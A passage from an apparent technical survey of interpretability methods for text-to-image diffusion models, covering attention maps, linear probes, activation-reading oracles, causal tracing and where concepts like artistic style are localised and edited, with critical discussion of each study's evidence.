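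However, this evidence applies to the full set of attention weights, not directly to a DAAM heat map, which sums them. Hertz and colleagues kept the maps from different heads and steps separate and averaged them only for display. Many different sets of weights have the same sum, and they need not all produce the same picture. The edits therefore support using attention to study the model, but they do not show that a summed map is a faithful summary.

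The number of steps that reuse the old weights also matters. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and reused the weights at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. When they reused them only in the early steps, when the layout forms, the model could draw a car. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, recorded DAAM maps at each of 30 steps and found a similar pattern, with attention shifting most in the early steps and little later on. A summed map counts all steps equally, so much of its clear outline may come from late steps, when the layout has already settled. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may mistake such maps for proof of causation.

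Liu and colleagues found another way to preserve the layout. When they reused cross-attention weights in all layers of Stable Diffusion, a dog would not fully turn into a rabbit and a black car would not turn coral. Reusing only the self-attention weights, which link image patches to each other, in layers 4 to 14 kept the structure and allowed the edit. The two findings are compatible, because fixing either kind of attention can preserve a layout. They also imply that a map from words to patches leaves out part of what determines where objects appear.

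### Building the attribution into the model

Another way to get faithful maps is to design a network whose calculations directly give each word's contribution. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, did this by replacing the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one made of B-cos units. Each unit computes

$$f(x;w)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x$$

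where $\hat w$ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1. The cosine is near 1 or −1 when the input lines up with the weights and near 0 when it does not. For $B$ above 1, a unit can give a strong output only if its weights resemble the input. The units add no constant terms, so the whole network amounts to multiplying the input $x$ by a single matrix $W(x)$, which depends on that input. Each prompt token then has its own share of the output, and in a network with no other inputs these shares would add up to the complete picture.

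Besides the prompt, a diffusion model has other inputs, including the noisy image and the step number, which act like constant terms in the calculation. Bernold and colleagues therefore checked how much of a picture they could rebuild from the words' contributions alone. For "a penguin with green hat", the rebuilt image was too dark. After they corrected the brightness, the mean squared error was 0.0045, or a typical error of about 7 per cent of the brightness range. No comparable check exists for a DAAM map, because attention weights cannot be added up to give a picture.

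They also calculated a relevance score for each token:

$$S_i=\frac{\left|\sum_{p}\,(W_i(x)\,x_i)_p\right|}{\sum_j\left|\sum_{p}\,(W_j(x)\,x_j)_p\right|}$$

The inner sums run over all pixels and colour channels $p$. On average, "flamingo" scored 27.8 per cent and "a" scored 3.0 per cent. In a picture where the model failed to draw a requested shark, "shark" scored 0.18 per cent. This suggests the score could identify missing objects. But the researchers trained the model on pictures of only five things (bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins), so the shark was an easy case.

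The score can also miss effects. The model stores each colour value together with its opposite, such as "red" and "not red". If a word raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, the contributions cancel and the word scores zero, even though it has changed the colour. The scores also do not predict what deleting a word would do, because changing the prompt changes the matrix $W(x)$.

The design has serious drawbacks. The researchers had to train a new network for one million steps on 100,000 image-caption pairs. They left out the autoencoder and worked directly on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. To keep each token's meaning separate, they did without the context that CLIP's text encoder normally adds, so the vector for "bat" is the same in a prompt about a cave as in one about a baseball stadium. The pictures were worse than those of an ordinary Stable Diffusion network trained on the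 same data. The method cannot explain FLUX.1 or any other existing model, because it works only for networks built from these units.

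## Reading what the model represents while it draws

Researchers can study a network's internal calculations without redesigning it. They record its activations and train a small extra model, called a probe, to predict a property of the finished picture from them. If a probe can predict from the activations at step 5 that a cube will be red, those activations contain information about the cube's colour. This doesn't show that the denoiser uses the information, which is harder to establish.

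### How to train a linear probe

The simplest probe is linear. For a property with two values, such as red or not red, it computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the cube will be red. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and a denoising step. Researchers often train a separate probe for each combination, to see where and when a property becomes readable.
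2. Generate many pictures, save the activations and label each finished picture, usually with another network.
3. Fit $w$ and $b$ on some of the pictures.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on pictures from prompts it has not seen.
5. Compare this accuracy with controls, such as a probe trained on a network with random weights.
6. Change the activations along $w$ and generate the picture again, to see whether the cube changes colour.

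Accuracy on the training pictures means little, because a linear probe can almost always separate 500 pictures perfectly when each activation has 1,280 numbers, even if the labels are random. The probe also needs to be tested on new prompts, because it may have learned to recognise fire engines instead of the colour red.

A larger probe can find patterns that a linear one misses, but it may also compute the property itself from simpler information. Researchers must choose in advance which property a probe will look for, whereas sparse autoencoders, another way of reading activations, do not require this choice.

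### Depth and objects in the early steps

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without depth data, represents the geometry of a scene. They generated 1,000 pictures from different prompts, in 15 steps each. After removing unsuitable ones, such as distorted pictures and flat comic art, they had 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them. One existing network outlined the main object in each picture, and another estimated the depth at every pixel.

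The researchers trained probes on all 16 self-attention layers at all 15 steps. Each probe used the same weights at every location and took only that location's activation as input, so it could not use the surrounding activations to work out an outline. The researchers scored outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. They scored depth maps by root mean squared error.

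| Network | Step | Dice for main object (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random weights (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

In some pictures, a probe could outline the object at step 2, when the decoded latent would look mostly like noise to a person. The outlining network could not find the object in those early pictures, and in one example the depth network failed until step 11. But these networks were given pictures decoded from the noisy latent. They might have found the object sooner in pictures decoded from $\hat z_0$, the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture, which would have been blurred but much cleaner.

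To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. Keeping the same prompt and starting noise, they then adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline. When they did this in the first five steps, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. In a similar test with depth maps, adjusting the activations in the first three steps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

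The baseline was an unchanged picture, which is a weaker comparison than a picture made with an equally large random change to the activations. But a random change would probably not move a motorbike to a chosen place, so this is still good causal evidence. The probes were most accurate in the late steps, when changing the activations could no longer move the object effectively, so a probe's accuracy does not by itself show that changing the activations it reads will change the picture.

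### Choices that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" does not specify a gender, but the picture usually shows one. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated many pictures from such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had a classifier label them. They then trained probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations, averaged over all image patches. When every picture comes from the same prompt, the probe cannot use the text to predict the label.

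Probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. The researchers suggest that the prompt has no word for gender for cross-attention to pass on, so self-attention combines chance details in the noise, such as hair in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

They tested this by adding the probe's direction to the activations:

$$H'=H+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

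The size of $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and its sign sets whether the picture moves towards a man or a woman. The researchers picked the direction at random for each batch of pictures. Without steering, their imbalance score was 0.564, or a split of about 90 to 10 between the genders. Steering after cross-attention layers lowered it to 0.365 (about 76 to 24), and steering after self-attention layers in the same blocks lowered it to 0.085 (about 56 to 44).

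In another test, they steered 100 of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 layers with the best probes produced Obama in 83 per cent of pictures, compared with 51 per cent for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 self-attention layers reached 91 per cent but changed the rest of the picture more. The prompt sometimes produces Obama without any steering, so steering the random layers may not account for all of the 51 per cent.

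Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model uses a different mechanism to settle a detail when the prompt specifies it than when it doesn't. Their probes could distinguish men drawn for "a photo of a person" from men drawn for "a photo of a man" 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and the figure for dark hair was 89 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the two prompts have different text vectors, which leave traces in the activations even if the mechanism is the same. Directions learned from the two kinds of prompt also balanced gender about equally well, with imbalance scores of 0.089 and 0.087.

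### Drawing from the middle of the text encoder

Probes need labels, and it is hard to label everything that makes a picture look like a particular animal. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, used the denoiser itself to read the text encoder. The denoiser normally receives vectors from the encoder's last layer. They gave it the output $h^l$ of an earlier layer $l$ instead:

$$I=\mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^l)\big)$$

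Here $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the encoder's final normalisation, which rescales the vectors, and Diff is the rest of the image generator. Without the normalisation, the pictures were meaningless.

The researchers applied this to every fourth layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1's CLIP encoder and of the T5 encoder in DeepFloyd IF, another open model. People and GPT-4V answered roughly 66,560 questions about the pictures. The main results cover prompts for which the last layer produced a correct picture. In DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, coloured objects between layers 16 and 20, and pairs such as "a red dog and a white cat" between layers 20 and 24.

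Early layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting. Only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

Rare concepts also needed more layers. Toker and colleagues compared animals whose Wikipedia pages had at least 1,500 views a day, such as the kangaroo, with animals whose pages had fewer than 800, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope. Common animals appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones were mostly correct only in the top layers. In T5, a rare animal often began as a generic animal, then became a mammal or bird, and finally the right species. In CLIP, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal.

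The two encoders also differed in which of two objects they produced first. T5 more often began with the noun that the other depended on grammatically, wherever it appeared in the sentence, while CLIP more often began with the noun mentioned first.

The method can distinguish failures that look alike in the final picture. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced each object correctly on its own, but the last layer failed to combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Of the prompts for two coloured objects, the researchers examined those that failed most often. In 40 per cent of these failures in DeepFloyd and 70 per cent in Stable Diffusion, at least one object never appeared in its correct colour at any earlier layer.

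However, the denoiser learned to use vectors only from the last layer. If it does not draw a dik-dik from layer 8's vectors, those vectors may lack information specific to dik-diks, or they may contain it in a form the denoiser cannot use. A linear probe trained on layer 8 could help to distinguish these two cases.

### A language model that reads activations

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about a picture that an image model has not yet finished. They based this model, called the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, on similar readers for language models.

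The oracle reads activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks, which was run for 28 steps. At each step, a block's activations consist of 1,536 numbers for each of 1,024 image patches. A small convolutional network condenses these into 64 vectors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B receives the vectors, followed by the question, and writes an answer. Training adjusts the convolutional network and a small set of extra weights in the language model but leaves the image model unchanged.

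The training data came from 500,000 prompts, with one picture for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about five question-answer pairs per picture, or 2,499,010 in total. Two-fifths were about things stated in the prompt and the rest about details it left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was what colour the letter is (dark green). To remove questions with predictable answers, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna each picture-specific question on its own and discarded nearly 89,000 pairs because it guessed the answer with enough confidence.

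They trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21, using activations from blocks 8, 14 and 20. Each took about nine days on one graphics processor. The test had 6,000 questions about 1,000 new pictures. In one control the oracle received no activations, and in another it received activations shuffled between questions. A vision model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, answered the same questions from the decoded estimate $\hat z_0$. These are the percentages of correct answers at step 6:

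| Reader | Stated in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision model with half-finished picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge for these figures. GPT-5.6 Luna was the main judge, but it had also written the training answers and might have favoured its own wording. The two judges agreed on more than 90 per cent of the oracle's answers. Nobody compared either judge's verdicts with human ones.

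The oracle also did better than the vision model and both controls at steps 13 and 21. Its accuracy stayed about the same on things stated in the prompt but tended to rise on details the prompt left open. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy improved little on questions about layout, lighting, viewpoint and whether something was present, which suggests that the model determines these properties early. It improved much more on textures, exact types of object, clothing, hair and colours. Accuracy on colours and materials rose mainly between steps 6 and 13, and on counts between steps 13 and 21.

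This order fits Chen and colleagues' finding that layout forms early, but some categories are easier to guess than others. A reader can often answer "Is the person wearing glasses?" correctly without any activations, so a high score at step 6 may partly reflect easy questions. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the oracle cannot extract it.

Omer Dahary and colleagues had published a related reader in October 2026. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, it uses the activations of text tokens to answer questions about pictures of a single person. Dahary and colleagues also found substantial information about the final picture at early steps.

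### Answers that the reader supplies itself

The oracle answered more than a third of the questions about open details correctly without any activations. A language model has general knowledge about what pictures contain, and the oracle also learned from 2.5 million training answers what Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually draws.

Suppose the prompt is "a bride in a garden" and the question is what the bride is holding. If the image model draws a bouquet 80 per cent of the time, a reader that recovers only the word "bride" from the activations can answer "a bouquet" and be right equally often, even if the activations contain no information about the bouquet. Shuffling the activations does not rule this out, because it removes the information about the prompt along with everything specific to the picture.

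Yamamoto and colleagues therefore also gave the prompt to an ordinary language model, and gave the vision model both the prompt and the half-finished picture. The oracle still did better than either on open details. But neither model had trained on the oracle's training questions, so neither had the same chance to learn the image model's tendencies or to practise reading blurred pictures. A fairer control would train both on the oracle's data, with prompts or half-finished pictures in place of activations.

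Another good test would use two seeds for the same prompt. If one seed produces a bride holding a bouquet and the other a bride holding a hat, a reader that relies on the prompt cannot get both right. The rise in accuracy between steps 6 and 21 is better evidence than the comparison at a single step, because the prompt stays the same. The rise shows that the later activations contain details specific to the picture, but not how much of the accuracy at step 6 comes from guessing.

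### Testing whether the model uses what the oracle reads

Even a correct reading shows only that the information is present in a layer. An earlier layer may have computed the colour of a door, and later layers may pass it along without using it. Yamamoto and colleagues tested the connection between this information and the picture in two ways.

First, they used the oracle to steer the image model. For each of eight attributes, such as pencil sketch or rain, they wrote three questions with a desired answer $a^+$ and an undesired answer $a^-$, for example "Pencil" and "Photography". They then trained a small set of extra weights in the image model to minimise the average of

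$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(\ell(a^+)-\ell(a^-))}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the oracle gives an answer at step 6. Another term in the loss kept the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original ones.

They compared this with the same training using the vision model, and with Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns from pairs of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". They limited the average change in the pictures, measured by a score called DreamSim, so that a method could not succeed by replacing the whole picture. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the desired attribute.

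| Method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Oracle | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The oracle's large lead over Concept Sliders at the tightest limit may partly come from the choice of strengths. The researchers tried six strengths for the oracle but four for Concept Sliders, each twice the one before. For watercolours, Concept Sliders went from 19 per cent success at a limit of 0.3 to 100 per cent at 0.4, so a strength between those tested might have done much better at 0.3. The researchers also chose the strengths using the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the final scores.

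If the oracle had relied on meaningless patterns, training the image model to change the oracle's answers would probably not have produced pencil sketches. So what the oracle reads is connected to what the model draws. But the training changed many layers, and the extra weights were active at every step, so the sketches may have come from changes that accompany the pattern the oracle reads rather than from the pattern itself.

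In the second test, they looked for the components that affect an attribute. They generated pictures from pairs of prompts, such as one with a red door and one with a blue door, using the same starting noise. For 1,375 components, mostly attention heads, they estimated how much each one's output affects the oracle's answer:

$$S_c=\big(o_c^{\text{red}}-o_c^{\text{blue}}\big)\cdot \bar g_c$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ in each of the two runs, and $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue", averaged over 32 mixtures of the two runs' inputs. This is a fast approximation to causal tracing, which swaps components between runs one at a time.

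They then checked the scores by replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other run. Over 80 pairs of pictures and five attributes, replacing the top four components changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for four components chosen with the vision model and 8 per cent for four random ones. With 32 components, the figures were 86, 60 and 13 per cent. The oracle's advantage came mainly from style and wetness. For door colour, the two methods did equally well with 16 or 32 components.

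One component in the first block scored highly for every attribute, so it may matter for pictures in general. The researchers therefore also tested whether the selected components were specific to an attribute. When they trained extra weights on only the eight highest-scoring components for an attribute, they succeeded in 34 per cent of pictures, compared with 17 per cent using the top eight for a different attribute and 8 per cent using eight random components. This is causal evidence that the selected components affect the attribute, but it does not show that the model uses the information in the same form as the oracle.

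### Predicting a bad picture early

A probe can be useful even when nobody knows whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the quality of a finished picture from early attention maps. They measured quality with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. For FLUX.1, the rank correlation between predicted and final scores was 0.52 after one of 25 steps, 0.76 after five and 0.79 after ten. After five steps, it was 0.73 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.69 for Qwen-Image. The researchers chose test pictures that covered a wide range of quality, which tends to raise such correlations.

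The probe makes choosing among seeds faster. Generating ten complete pictures took 147 seconds, while starting ten and finishing only the most promising one took 43. But the chosen FLUX.1 pictures had an average ImageReward score of 1.06, compared with 1.02 for a random seed, and a single picture takes only 15 seconds. The gain for Stable Diffusion XL was larger, from 0.71 to 0.82. A probe can achieve a high correlation by detecting difficult prompts, even if it is not very good at predicting which seed suits a given prompt.

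In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) read the denoiser's activations instead of its attention maps. They ran five seeds for 20 per cent of the steps and finished only the most promising, which takes $0.2+0.8/5=0.36$ of the computation needed to finish all five. For Stable Diffusion 2, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.49 to 1.59. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect selector would need scores for the same prompt to have a standard deviation of about 0.95 to achieve this gain. The seed would therefore have to matter far more here than Cui and colleagues' small gains suggest it does for FLUX.1.

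Cui and colleagues also found that attention to a word was often scattered when the object it named was missing from the finished picture. In one picture of a child in a playroom, the attention map for "building blocks" was scattered at step 5, and no blocks appeared in the end. The scattered attention did not necessarily cause the omission.

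## Finding which components carry a concept

Researchers can change the activations in chosen components, rather than only read them, and see how the picture changes. Since 2023, several groups have used such interventions to look for the layers that carry a concept, such as Van Gogh's style or a president's face. The layers they find depend on the model and the type of intervention.

### How causal tracing works

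Researchers first used causal tracing on language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate the picture normally and save each layer's activations at every denoising step. This is the clean run.
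2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate again. In this corrupted run, the house loses the style.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activations with those from the clean run at every step.
4. Measure how much of the style has returned, then repeat step 3 for the next layer.

The measure is CLIPScore, which rates how well the picture fits the caption. The effect of layer $a$ is

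$$E(a)=\left|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_a,c)-\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corr}},c)\,\right|$$

where $c$ is the original caption, $x_a$ is the picture with layer $a$ restored and $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted picture. The second term is the same for every layer, so the researchers used only the first.

To set a threshold for calling a layer causal, the researchers had people judge whether the restored pictures matched the caption on ten prompts for each attribute. They took the layers that passed on all ten, averaged each one's CLIPScore, and used the lowest average as the threshold. They then applied it to 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions.

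### Many sites in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

In the U-Net, causal layers were spread widely, with more in the half that enlarges the grid, and their positions depended on the attribute. For example, restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring cross-attention in the bottleneck brought back only actions.

Restoring most cross-attention layers individually had little effect, which is surprising because the text enters the U-Net through these layers. But when one is restored, all the others still receive the corrupted prompt, so the test can miss layers that work only together.

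Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run can also overstate a layer's role. By the later steps of the clean run, the activations already contain much of the finished picture, so copying them copies that picture too. In one experiment, Basu and colleagues restored a convolutional block and replaced the whole prompt with noise in every later cross-attention layer, and the requested objects still appeared. The block's activations were enough to produce the objects, but earlier layers may have formed them.

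The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only the first of 24 self-attention layers restored the concept, and only at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". This held for all four attributes. Later layers still contribute, since Toker and colleagues' pictures from intermediate layers showed rare animals taking shape only near the final layers.

The researchers used this site to edit the model. Their method, DiffQuickFix, changes one weight matrix in the first self-attention layer so that the model treats one phrase as another, for example "Eiffel Tower" as "Taj Mahal". It finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

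$$\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $k_i$ is its input for the old phrase, and $v_i$ is its original output for the new phrase. The second term keeps the change small. The solution needs no training:

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

If all these quantities were single numbers, with $W_0=1$, $k=1$ and $v=3$, then $\lambda=0.01$ would give $W=2.98$, almost the full change from 1 to 3, and $\lambda=1$ would give $W=2$.

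An edit takes less than a second. After one edit for "President of the United States", the pictures' similarity to Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit in the other eleven self-attention layers did not produce the intended changes.

### Newer models without a single site

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the same single site in its text encoder, but Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd had no such site. In the U-Net, about 5 per cent of Stable Diffusion XL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layer.

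The researchers concluded that a single site arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. DeepFloyd uses T5, and Stable Diffusion XL combines two CLIP-type encoders. The explanation fits, but it rests on two exceptions that also differ from early Stable Diffusion in other ways. Stable Diffusion XL may lack a single site because, if both encoders receive the corrupted word, repairing a layer in one leaves the other's output corrupted.

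### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Their replacement for causal tracing, LocoGen, changes the prompt given to a few cross-attention layers. Most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while $m$ adjacent layers receive a neutral prompt such as "a painting". If the style disappears, it depended on those layers receiving the artist's name.

LocoGen tries every group of $m$ adjacent layers and picks the starting layer

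$$j^*=\arg\min_j\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(T_i,\,I_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the original prompt and $I_i^{(j)}$ is the picture made with the neutral prompt in layers $j$ to $j+m-1$. For facts, such as who is president, it looks for the highest similarity to the new answer instead. The researchers use the smallest $m$ that works. Considering only adjacent layers keeps the search short. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 groups of three neighbours but 54,740 possible groups of three.

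The table gives the first layer of each group and, in brackets, the number of layers.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| OpenJourney | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 (3) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 (3) | 15 (5) | 45 (3 or 5; the paper gives both) |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

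In DeepFloyd, Van Gogh's style responded from layer 12 and Monet's from layer 16. The British monarch responded from layer 6 and the US president from layer 12. These differences give little reason to assign style or facts to a single layer in this model.

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney. It has the same sites as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the researchers took as a sign that architecture matters more than training data. However, Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but different sites. OpenJourney may have kept the sites of the model it started from.

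LocoGen and causal tracing can disagree without either being wrong, because a group of layers can be necessary for a style without any one of them being sufficient. Causal tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to restore a concept when the prompt is corrupted elsewhere. LocoGen tests whether the concept survives when only a few layers lose it.

Five people rated 132 pairs of pictures to check LocoGen's results in the four models other than DeepFloyd. The paper reports a "verification rate" of 92.58 per cent, but this counts every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (the greatest change). For style, only 37.5 per cent of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 62 per cent for objects and 87 per cent for facts. All the pairs came from the selected layers, so the ratings don't show how much other layers would have changed the pictures.

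In the selected layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers also identified the neurons whose activations differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of these, out of 1,280 neurons, weakened the style, but switching off more also made the pictures worse. Other research studies individual attention heads, including heads that handle spatial relations.

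The accompanying editing method, LocoEdit, applies a formula like DiffQuickFix's to the key and value matrices of the selected layers. It worked on the Stable Diffusion models and OpenJourney, but in DeepFloyd the edits produced meaningless pictures. The researchers suspect that DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, is responsible. In CLIP's text encoder, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the last token of "Van Gogh" collects most of the information about the name. In T5, later tokens also contain some of this information, and the edit does not change them.

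### Localisation in diffusion transformers

LocoGen relies on the text vectors staying the same from layer to layer, which they do not in FLUX. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a method that works for FLUX and for two other diffusion transformers, PixArt-α and SANA. It first measures how much each prompt token $j$ adds to each image patch $i$ in a block:

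$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\rVert$$

For head $h$, $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. The result is the length of the vector that the token adds to the patch, not just its attention weight. The researchers average this length over patches, prompts and seeds for the words that name the concept, then rank the blocks by this average.

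This ranking is only correlational, so they test it by giving the top $K$ blocks a neutral prompt. For FLUX, they run the model once with the original prompt and once with the neutral prompt. In the original run, they replace the text vectors entering the selected blocks with those from the neutral run.

High-ranking blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA's ten blocks and more spread out across PixArt-α's 28. In FLUX, changing two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters such as Batman. Characters, celebrities and landmarks all disappeared more easily than animals.

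Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX stores information about animals more diffusely than information about celebrities. But a small change can make a celebrity's face unrecognisable and still leave a giraffe easy to recognise. The scores from the question-answering model used as the judge may therefore drop more for celebrities even if the intervention damages both pictures equally.

The number of blocks that had to be changed to remove an artistic style also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the style of about 80 per cent of artists, but Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. GPT-4o, given lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks, generated the hypothesis that simple, abstract styles need fewer. The hypothesis is reasonable, but GPT-4o's output is weak evidence for it, because language models usually produce a pattern when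 prompted to find one in lists of names.

The ranking does not always find the blocks with the largest effect. On PixArt-α, the researchers also tried every run of six neighbouring blocks. The best run lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six top-ranked blocks. The top-ranked blocks had 86 per cent of the best run's effect, and finding them was about 28 times faster than trying every run.

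In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues extended the method to generators such as Infinity, which predict a coarse version of the whole picture and then add detail at finer scales. They scored every combination of layer, scale and position in the picture. Concepts appeared first at coarse scales and at relatively few positions. Because the scores are averages over many prompts, they are higher at positions where the subject usually appears.

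When the researchers used neutral text at the top 5 per cent of positions for nudity in Infinity, a nudity detector's count over 4,703 prompts fell from 211 to 55. But FID, which measures how far a set of pictures differs from real photographs, rose from 29 to 52 on ordinary captions, so the selected positions evidently carried much more than nudity.

### Control, storage and the best place to edit

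Research on localisation often conflates three claims about a layer: that changing it changes a concept in the picture, that the model stores the concept there, and that it is the best place to edit the concept. Prompt swaps are good evidence that a layer controls a concept, but much weaker evidence that it stores the concept, because they only stop the layer from receiving the words. The weights that produce Van Gogh's brushstrokes could be in any layer that the words reach afterwards, directly or indirectly.

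DiffQuickFix, the text-encoder edit by Basu and colleagues, broke the link between a name and a picture, but the U-Net could still draw what the name had stood for. After they removed "Van Gogh" from the text encoder, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still bypassed the edit. After they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower.

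Prompt swaps also cannot find the layers that determine attributes the prompt does not specify, such as a person's gender, because there is no word to replace. Zaleska and colleagues therefore used probes.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the places that localisation identifies are also the best places to edit. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and traced 652 facts that it could reproduce, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They then overwrote each fact by editing one layer at a time, and checked whether edits worked better in layers where tracing had found a stronger effect.

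The tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Average success was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. An edit can apparently override a fact without modifying the site where tracing locates it. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a located site does not show that the site is necessary or better than others, because the same edit might work elsewhere.

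Researchers have tested parts of this question on image models, with more encouraging results. DiffQuickFix worked in only one of the text encoder's self-attention layers, the one that tracing had found. Choosing layers with Zaleska and colleagues' probes, or components with Yamamoto and colleagues' oracle, also gave better results than choosing them at random.

These comparisons support using localisation to choose where to intervene, but none fully matches the GPT-J experiment. A full match would require locating many concepts separately, editing each one in every layer, and checking whether differences in location predict which edits work. The DiffQuickFix results can't test this, because tracing found the same site for every concept.

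Other comparisons are weaker still. The LocoGen paper claims that local edits are better than editing every layer, but its only evidence for this is example pictures. Zarei and colleagues retrained five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove a style. This worked about as well as retraining the whole model and did less damage to other concepts. But changing fewer weights would probably do less damage whichever blocks were chosen, and they did not try five other blocks.

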